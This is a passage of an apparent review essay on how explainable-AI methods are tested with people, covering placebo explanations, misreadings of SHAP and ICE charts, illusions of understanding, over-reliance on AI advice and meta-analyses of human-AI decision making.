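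This is probably a large undercount, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. To make the shortlist, a title or abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" followed almost immediately by a word from a short list that included "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview", but not "study" or "survey". For example, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a chess experiment on about a hundred people. Its abstract mentions XAI, user studies and user surveys, but contains none of the required phrases.

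| Count | Papers | How the count identified tests on people | Share with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 12 AI conferences, 2014–2020 | Researchers reviewed every paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | An AI model answered questions about every paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI, about a decade | Set phrases in the title or abstract, then researchers read 253 papers | 0.7% |

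The counts also cover different kinds of papers. Suh and colleagues included almost any paper with the right words in its title or abstract, except reviews. Many of those papers probably apply an existing method such as SHAP to a new dataset and have no method of their own to test. Suh and colleagues reasonably argue that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, the true share would still be only 7%, which is not far below the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found.

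The gap between 11% and 22% seems to come partly from the choice of conferences. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025, about 19% and 20% claimed to include a user study. The samples were small, with fewer than 200 papers in all, but the results are close to the figure from Nauta and colleagues, who included both conferences. A reasonable estimate for leading AI conferences is therefore between one paper in ten and one in five. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which neither count covered.

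Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the works included the claim that explanations serve users, but most of them included no test of this with users.

### Arguments against testing on people

Experiments on people take time and money, and Nauta and colleagues list several other reasons researchers avoid them. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that reflects the network more closely may score worse in a user study. Participants, like experts, may blame a faithful explanation for the model's faults. Results from different studies are hard to compare. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge, and testing a method too early may lead researchers to abandon a promising idea.

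The first two objections are serious if researchers ask people whether an explanation looks right. They are much weaker if researchers ask people to predict the model's outputs, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model should help people predict its mistakes, even if the explanation looks odd. The last two objections are mainly about timing. An inventor choosing among a thousand settings needs a computed measure, but those objections don't justify relying on one when a lender is about to send the same kind of letter to every refused applicant.

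AI models now do much of the judging in industry. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, five of them at large technology companies. Those five said that automated judges were almost always the default for grading open-ended text, because they have to work fast and human ratings are often infeasible. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One typically collects them for a small part of the data and compares them with the automated scores. Without such a comparison, nobody knows whether an automated judge's scores are related to how an explanation affects its readers.

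### How a user study can mislead

Hossain and colleagues also built ExCritique, a tool that displays automated scores for large collections of AI-written explanations. They tested it on 16 AI researchers and practitioners, who used both ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style display. With ExCritique, participants flagged more examples as potential problems and reported a better understanding of the explanations' quality, though some preferred the spreadsheet-style display for close inspection. The study has weaknesses that are common in the field. The tool's inventors ran the study and chose the display to compare it with, which was fairly basic. Flagging more examples is an improvement only if the flags are right, and participants judged for themselves whether their understanding had improved.

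In many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, the participants were college students, whose responses may reveal little about how a pilot or a doctor would read the same explanation. Some may have been the researchers' own students, who would have had a reason to prefer their professor's method if they could guess which one it was. Other papers relied on two or three domain experts, too few to support a general claim.

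Researchers can run a survey carefully and still ask the wrong question. Stefanowski describes such a survey, which Zofia Frackowiak designed for her master's thesis. She showed people photographs of animals, each with up to six heat maps from three explanation methods, and asked them to pick the best one or two maps without telling them which method had produced which. A pilot had shown that the methods' different graphics confused people, so she redrew all the maps in one style. Across 148 responses, one method scored 1,045 points, and the other two scored 763 and 643.

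Frackowiak also asked participants which body parts mattered most for recognising each animal. For some animals, the answers correlated strongly with the maps participants chose. People who expected stripes to matter for a tiger, for instance, tended to prefer the winning method. The survey is good evidence of which maps fit people's ideas about tigers, but not of which maps show how the network recognises them.

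### Placebo explanations

According to Shymanski and colleagues, many researchers compare people who get an explanation with people who get none, and ask both groups how satisfied they are. If the people who got an explanation are more satisfied, the reason may be its content or merely the fact that they received one. Medical trials separate these possibilities by giving some patients a placebo. A *placebo explanation* is text that looks like an explanation but gives no information about why the model produced its output.

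The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published in 1978. They approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone using a copying machine.

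*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app would use the details to work out calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

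On most questions about trust, the typical answer was higher in both groups with explanations than in the group without. Eight of the ten people given placebo explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

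With ten people in a group, a difference of four to none could easily be chance. The placebos also had some content. One included a promise that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and participants mentioned this promise when they gave their reasons. It may have persuaded people more than the word "since" that followed it. Eiband and colleagues present the study as a first result and sensibly conclude that researchers should compare an explanation with a placebo, not only with no explanation, before they credit its content.

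### The chess experiment

Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger study that also measured what people had learned. They recruited online workers who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles, followed by five test puzzles to solve without help. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When someone made a mistake in practice, the program recommended the best move. One group got only this recommendation. The placebo group also read something like "This move is the most advantageous", and the third group read an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

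A puzzle's score was

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}}$$

so fewer mistakes and faster solutions both raised it. Each puzzle needed two moves. Someone who found them in 30 seconds would score 0.129, and someone who took 48 seconds would score 0.102.

| Explanations | People in the test, after exclusions | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
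| None | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The placebo group did best in practice and worst in the test. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the program, and how much its explanations had helped. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues had made five predictions, and two of them held:

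| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Placebos satisfy people more than no explanation | Not supported |
| 2. Placebos and informative explanations satisfy people equally | Supported, in that no significant difference appeared |
| 3. Informative explanations lead to better test scores than no explanation | Not supported |
| 4. Informative explanations lead to better test scores than placebos | Supported (p = 0.024) |
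| 5. People rate informative explanations as more explanatory than placebos | Not supported |

The fourth result is the most important: informative explanations taught people something that placebos did not, but participants' ratings did not reflect the difference. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that all three versions of the program were equally good.

The rest of the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Shymanski and colleagues write there that the experiment demonstrated that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality, but this was their first prediction, and it failed. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared. The second prediction held only because they found no difference, and with about 30 people in each group they could easily have missed one.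 They excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This removed about 44% of the attempts in every group, so it probably didn't favour any of them, but it left few people to compare.

### A follow-up and some limits

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) fixed some of these problems in a study of 189 people, in three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which an invented person should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. The placebo explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative one was that this person would live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments.

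In the test, people with informative explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those with placebos and 2.87 for those with no explanation. The difference between informative explanations and placebos was again statistically significant. This time, the researchers also used an *equivalence test*, which can show that two averages are close, rather than just fail to show that they differ. Average satisfaction with the program differed between these two groups by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The ratings of how much the explanations had helped were inconclusive, with neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

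However, people who rated the explanations as helpful did tend to make smaller errors (a correlation of magnitude 0.32), whereas satisfaction with the program was almost unrelated to performance. This is perhaps not surprising, since one of the three statements behind the satisfaction score was "I enjoyed the AI agent".

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand instead of testing an explanation method, and measured whether people had learned chess tactics or pension rules. In these tasks, the reason for the program's answer is also the reason the answer is right. But a loan model's reason for refusing an applicant may have little to do with whether the applicant would repay. The experiments therefore show that satisfaction may not reflect a difference in learning, but they don't show how well LIME or SHAP helps people understand a model.

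*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people judge how large a model's error is. All participants saw the model's SHAP values. Some also got an explanation that a language model had written for that case, and others got a placebo, an explanation it had written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the placebo, differences well within chance. The right explanations made people significantly more confident, and the placebos had nearly the same effect. Without the placebo group, a researcher might have credited the extra confidence to what the explanations said.

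Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who read plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI system's prediction. Researchers therefore have to measure the size and direction of the placebo effect in each experiment rather than assume them.

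Believing that an AI system is helping can also act as a placebo. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* quotes the researcher Welsch, who concludes that many studies may have been "skewed in favor of AI systems" because they did not control for this effect. Experimenters should therefore give every group the same description of the system.

### Designing a sound test

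A lender that wants to know whether its refusal letters work should ask someone who didn't design them to test them, because a designer who ran the test would also choose the questions and the comparison. The tester first needs to state an audience and a task, such as people without AI training working out what would get an application approved. A vaguer aim, such as helping customers trust the lender, is hard to test.

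Some participants would get the real letter and others a placebo of the same length and tone, which might say that the lender had assessed all the information in the application and that the score was too low. The tester could instead use another applicant's letter, as in *Quality Without Usefulness*. That would be closer to the real letter in style and detail, but participants might then do better with the real letter only because the other one was false. Shymanski and colleagues reject false explanations as a baseline, and the placebo seems the better choice for a first test. A third group would get the decision alone. If the budget allows, a fourth could get a letter written by an experienced loan officer, since Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations by people an important baseline for real tasks. In the US, lenders have to give real applicants the real reasons, so the participants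 would be volunteers who read about invented applications, which makes this a test on a simplified task.

The main measure should be demonstrated understanding, meaning how well people answer questions about the model or predict its output. The tester can run the model to get the right answers. Some questions should be ones people would get wrong using common sense alone. Otherwise, they could do well without learning anything from the letter. In the loan example, many people would guess that the lender would have approved the applicant if their income had been typical, but it would still have refused. The tester can also ask about satisfaction, but the answers shouldn't decide the result.

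Before collecting data, the tester should publish a plan that fixes the main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. Without a plan, a researcher could report whichever result looked better. In the pension experiment, Shymanski and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. Informative explanations did not do significantly better than no explanation when the measure was errors in years (p = 0.073), but they did when it was the bonus that participants earned (p = 0.036).

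The number of participants depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose each person answers one question, and that 60% would get it right with the placebo and 70% with the real letter. The usual standards are 5% significance, which limits false alarms to one in 20 when there is no difference, and 80% power, which means detecting a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each group is

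$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. This gives (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.01, or about 356 people per group, and 1,068 for three groups. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, the tester would need about 1,470 per group.

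Most of the placebo experiments were far smaller. By the same formula, groups of 25, as in the chess test, can reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reaches about 93%. Groups of ten, as in the nutrition study, are too small to reliably detect even a rise from 60% to 100%. The formula slightly understates what these studies could detect, because they used scores and ratings, which carry more information than a single right or wrong answer.

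The tester can also get more information from each person by asking more questions. If each participant answers k questions, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers, the number of people falls to

$$n_k=n\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, about 100 people per group would be enough, or about 300 for three groups. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 for the pension experiment.

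## What do people without AI training understand from explanations?

A refused applicant, unlike the people in the chess and pension experiments, needs to learn about a model, and might want to know several things. The loan model, for example, refuses anyone who scores below 55. The applicant might want to predict its decision about a friend who has a typical income and a high debt. They might want to spot an error, such as a debt they have already paid off. Or they might want to know what to change, which is their debt, because a typical income alone would still leave them at 50.

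Researchers can test each of these abilities. Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation exercises test whether people can predict an output and say what would change it. To test whether people notice errors, researchers can include some wrong outputs and count how many of them participants notice. These tests measure demonstrated understanding. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings are much easier to collect, but the placebo experiments showed that people can give similar ratings after learning different amounts.

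In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added SHAP and two other explanation methods to software for training models without programming, and tested it with ten novices and ten experts in machine learning. The novices tended to rate the explanations higher (p = 0.082), while the experts were more critical of missing detail. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the explanations suited novices better or whether novices couldn't tell what was missing.

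Perceived understanding still matters because people act on it. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, explanations written by a language model made people feel they understood an AI system better. Those whose perceived understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust in the system.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand things such as the tides much better than they do. When people had to explain how these things work, they rated their own knowledge lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer.

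*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of single cases create the same illusion about a whole model. Participants imagined lending money through a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Red and blue shading showed which facts about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. Participants could also bring up other borrowers, or invent one and see the prediction. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features.

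Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online without one. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. After exploring the table, they wrote a description of how the model worked, predicted its output in eight cases, and saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding after each step:

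| When people rated their understanding (1–7) | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings, but the group's final average was lower than it had been before anyone saw an explanation. After exploring the explanations, the moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online group 2.66. That is about one more than the 1.9 expected from guessing, given that six questions had five possible answers and two had three.

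The test was harder than the rating scale implied. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, but six of the questions asked for the predicted risk to within a band of about 20 percentage points. The average answer was a little over one band away from the right one, so many people probably had a rough idea of how the model behaved. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations taught them anything. People could have done as well by studying the predictions, or by assuming that a bad credit history makes default more likely.

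The evidence for overconfidence is stronger. The online participants' ratings barely changed while they described the model and answered the questions, but 67% of them lowered their rating once they saw their results. The moderated participants became less confident earlier, when they had to put their understanding into words. An applicant who reads a refusal letter at home has no moderator or test result to prompt the same correction.

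### Predicting prices and predicting the model

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 crowd workers to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. In the first part of the study, everyone saw the system's predicted price. One group saw no explanation, and another saw SHAP values. A third group saw *point counterfactuals*, each a single set of changes to the house that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000. The last group saw *interval counterfactuals*, which gave a range for each feature, such as a living area between 85 and 95 square metres, instead of a single value.

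People who saw interval counterfactuals estimated the true prices of 20 houses significantly better than people who saw no explanations. Those who saw point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or SHAP values (p = 0.163) did not. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior for understanding, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The p-value for intervals was just under the usual threshold of 0.05 and the one for points was just over it, which is little reason to prefer intervals to points.

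This part of the experiment is also a doubtful measure of how well participants understood the model. They tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI system, so they could improve their estimates just by staying closer to its price. The second part was a better test. Participants saw 20 more houses without the predicted price and had to estimate both each house's value and the AI system's prediction. No group did significantly better than another on either question.

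The interval counterfactuals may therefore have helped people estimate house prices, but there is no sign that they helped anyone predict the model's output. They did affect trust. In the last part, participants could estimate a price themselves or leave it to the AI system, and the interval group chose the AI system more often than the group without explanations. That difference disappeared for houses with three of their ten features hidden.

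Earlier experiments on point counterfactuals also conflict. According to Röber and colleagues, people consistently report that these explanations are useful and satisfying, but tests of what people have learned only sometimes find an improvement.

### Noticing a mistake

To catch a model's error, a person has to know roughly what the right answer looks like. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied this knowledge by showing 96 English speakers handwritten images of both the digits they had grown up with and the numerals of Kannada, an Indian language. A neural network had labelled the images, and nine of the 21 labels for each kind of numeral were wrong. Before they started, participants saw a standard example of every numeral. As an explanation of the network's labels, they saw three similar images from its training data.

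When neutral answers are excluded, participants recognised 77% of the errors on familiar digits and 43% on Kannada digits, so they were more likely to accept a wrong Kannada label than to reject it. They were much better at judging correct labels, accepting 90% of them even for Kannada digits.

Every participant saw explanations, so this result is about familiarity and can't show whether the explanations helped. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment, by Kenny and colleagues, that included people without explanations. It used familiar digits, and people who were shown similar images as explanations rated the network's mistakes as less wrong than people without explanations did, though they still recognised them as mistakes. In Ford and Keane's own experiment, participants found the explanations more helpful when the label was right than when it was wrong, although someone looking for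 errors needs more help when the label is wrong.

*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups in Poland, where gathering wild mushrooms is a tradition: mushroom experts, computing students who were used to charts and data, and students of the social sciences and humanities. In interviews, the 39 participants thought aloud as they went through slides about a model that classified mushrooms as edible or not with 99.97% accuracy. The slides included LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and simple if-then rules.

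The mushroom experts compared the explanations with what they knew. All of them said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and they used the slides mainly to look for gaps in the data. Most students had no such knowledge. They tried to decipher the charts, and few asked whether the data matched real mushrooms. Some students who described their own knowledge as extensive said they would set it aside and follow the AI system. The computing students found the explanations easier to understand than the other students did, but Bobek and colleagues report that skill at reading charts made no significant difference to how well students interpreted them.

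Perceived understanding was again a poor guide to actual understanding. The mushroom experts called the explanations fairly understandable, but they often skipped the question of how the model worked and talked about mushrooms instead. The study had no prediction test, so this comparison rests on what people said and how the researchers interpreted it. Students may also have been guarded because the interviewers were teachers.

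### Reading too much into an explanation

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no machine learning training. The participants considered an imaginary applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network.

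The interviewees saw SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of *individual conditional expectation (ICE)* curves. An ICE curve shows how one person's score would change if a single feature varied and everything else stayed the same. After studying each explanation, they answered four questions using only that explanation. None of the explanations could answer all four, but the interviewees seldom said so. The numbers in the table are how many of the nine worked out an answer that the explanation could not support:

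| Question | SHAP values | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected Alex's score most? | can answer | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | can answer | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 | 1 | can answer |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | can answer | can answer |

One interviewee saw that three features had negative SHAP values and concluded that "we need to increase them". By the same reasoning, the refused applicant in the loan example should borrow more, because their high debt has a negative SHAP value. All nine interviewees took the slope or shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how much the feature had mattered. But a steep curve only means that the score would change a lot if the feature changed. Alex's value for that feature might be ordinary and explain none of the low score.

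The interviewees also treated Alex's curves as rules for everybody, which fails whenever features interact. A typical income would add 20 points to the refused applicant's loan score, but only 10 points to the score of someone whose debt is already typical. Participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues made similar generalisations. One decided that credit history affected the prediction in the same way for everyone, then found a counterexample. Others assumed that each additional dependant would push the risk in the same direction, and called the AI system illogical when this turned out to be wrong.

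More explanations didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Interviewees who saw all three explanations side by side tended to pick a favourite, use it for every question, and treat the others as confirmation or ignore them. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations did little better, because it never told them what was wrong with their first conclusion.

Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person studied either SHAP values or ICE curves for two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones. For six questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw SHAP values answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People who saw ICE curves recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable ones.

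Other participants first talked to an improved chatbot that told them when an explanation could not answer their question and then showed them one that could. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions when the explanation used SHAP values and 60.6% when it used ICE curves. Yet they did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand than people without a chatbot did, so their ratings alone would not have shown most of what they had learned.

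Some of the improvement may come from the extra six minutes or so that these participants spent on the study, or from learning that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. The latter cannot explain all of the improvement, because they also did better on the answerable questions. The scoring was strict, and someone who guessed from a negative SHAP value that more on-time payments would raise the score got no credit, even if the guess was true of the model.

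Explanations that are easy to read may be especially prone to this problem. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people. Participants best understood feature importance charts and maps of which inputs lead to which output, but also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. They found counterfactuals harder and read less into them. People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so the errors came from how people read them.

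People can also mistake an explanation of the model for a fact about the world. In Tešić and Hahn's experiments, counterfactual explanations of a salary model made people readier to recommend that a friend act on the factors in it. The effect came from seven of the nine factors, including a smart watch and expensive haircuts. There was no significant effect for the other two, a higher degree and the sector someone works in, which people already believed to raise pay. Ratings for those two were already high, which left little room for an increase, but it is still worrying that the explanations had most influence where there was least reason to believe in a cause. The overall effect was fairly small. An applicant may well misread a SHAP value in the same way, but Tešić and Hahn tested only counterfactuals.

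### Stand-ins for applicants and patients

These findings are hard to combine into a general answer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies for trust, understanding and task performance. The results differ partly because researchers use "understanding" to mean different things. The interval counterfactuals, for example, helped people guess house prices but didn't help them predict the model's output.

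In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) had lay people rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios such as a loan refusal or a medical diagnosis. The style people preferred depended on the reader and the situation. Because these were ratings, we can't tell from them which style taught people the most.

No participant in these experiments was reading about a decision that affected them. Röber and colleagues paid participants £1.50 for about 25 minutes, plus a chance to win a £50 gift card that depended on their performance in the last part. Someone who had just been refused a mortgage would presumably read more carefully, but it isn't clear how much that would help. In Chromik and colleagues' study, the moderated group spent 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations and the online group spent 3.8, but their test scores differed by only 0.19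 of a question. This comparison is rough because the two groups came from different populations.

Real applicants know their own finances, so they can see at once that a letter has the wrong debt, which a crowd worker reading about Alex can't do. Ford and Keane's results suggest that this kind of familiarity helps people a lot in catching errors. But many applicants have less education than the people in these studies. Chromik and colleagues recruited participants online and accepted only those with a university degree, and all but three of Röber and colleagues' 236 participants had one.

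Experiments on people facing real decisions appear to be rare. Few of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed involved even domain experts, and rejected applicants and patients usually aren't domain experts. None of the experiments described here tested whether people who had received a real refusal or diagnosis understood the reason, noticed a mistake in it, or knew what to do next.

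## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Unlike a refused applicant, who reads an explanation after the decision, a loan officer can read one beforehand and overrule the model. The hope is that seeing the model's reasons will help the officer follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The officer may not need to understand much about the model as a whole to do this. For example, an officer who sees that the model counted a debt the applicant had already paid off can reject that refusal without being able to predict the model's other decisions.

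Researchers worry most about *over-reliance*, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about planning meals for diabetes, first without help and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own.

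People can also rely on an AI too little, by overruling it when it is right. For a yes-or-no decision, accuracy depends on both kinds of mistake:

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,f+(1-a)(1-o)$$

Here a is how often the AI is right, f is how often the person follows it when it is right, and o is over-reliance. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow 2 percentage points more of its right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones. The first change raises accuracy by about 1.7 points and the second lowers it by 1.6. Average accuracy hardly changes, even though over-reliance rises by 10 points.

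### Compared with what?

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare people who get the AI's output and an explanation with people who get only the output. If the comparison group had no AI help, researchers would count the benefit of the AI's advice as a benefit of the explanation.

Even the right comparison can mislead if the AI is much more accurate than the people, because anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments on explanations, and in all of them the AI would have done better without the person. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the AI's help they were right 74.6% of the time, while the AI alone was right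 87.0% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighting on the words that LIME had picked out.

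On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone, and people who also saw the highlighted words scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors anyway.

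Better explanations didn't help. One of the researchers hand-picked the most convincing phrases in the reviews, but people who saw these did no better than people who saw LIME's choices. Another version also gave the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low, and this didn't significantly raise accuracy either. However, participants liked the hand-picked phrases combined with this second case. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who got both called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

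### The meta-analyses

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task, so it helps to pool many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

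AI explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied enormously, so an average near zero could hide some explanations that help and others that do harm.

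Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a pattern in the same experiments. In the typical study, people never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't find out when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with this feedback. People given explanations but no feedback did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). People given both tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the range of plausible values, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

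The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after every review whether they were right, and they beat both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well without explanations. A good score with feedback and explanations therefore doesn't show that the explanations contributed.

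Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who published the 2024 meta-analysis, have since built one that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and again finds that people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The improvement over people alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is limited evidence for explanations, because the baseline is a person without AI and the analysis was exploratory, with no correction for the number of factors tested.

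### Heat maps in a factory and on X-rays

Explanations have helped most in studies of people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the score. The study measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless items, so a person can't score well by approving everything.

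| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

As advocates of explanations hope, heat maps made the factory workers more likely to accept the AI's right answers and to reject its wrong ones, without slowing them down. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps scored higher than the AI itself.

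The radiologists improved for a different reason. With heat maps, they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI's reported scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so agreeing with it more often improved their accuracy. With so few errors, the increase in agreement with wrong answers could be chance, but there is no sign that heat maps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with and without heat maps found the same share of lesions (90.4%), and the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms is still useful, since one can send a healthy patient for a scan, but the benefit would shrink or disappear with a less accurate AI.

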